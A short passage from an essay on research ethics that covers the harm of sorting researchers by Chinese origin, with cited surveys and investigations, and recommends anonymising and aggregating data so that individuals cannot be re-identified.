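Sorting researchers by origin can hurt them. Sheehan and Zhuang describe US indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. They also cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS) cites a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. According to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions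 in China.

Information that seems harmless when a study is published can become dangerous later. The nanotechnology paper named its best-connected authors and marked those who held positions in China. Six years after it was published, the US National Institutes of Health began investigating hundreds of scientists, and AlShebli and colleagues report that most of the cases involved resources from China.

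Analysts should never classify a person by surname. They can use career histories that people have published themselves, replace names with codes before analysing the data, and release only totals. In a corpus with a dozen joint papers, they also need to merge small groups, because if a table shows one Chinese-trained author at a named university, anyone can identify that person by looking up the papers.
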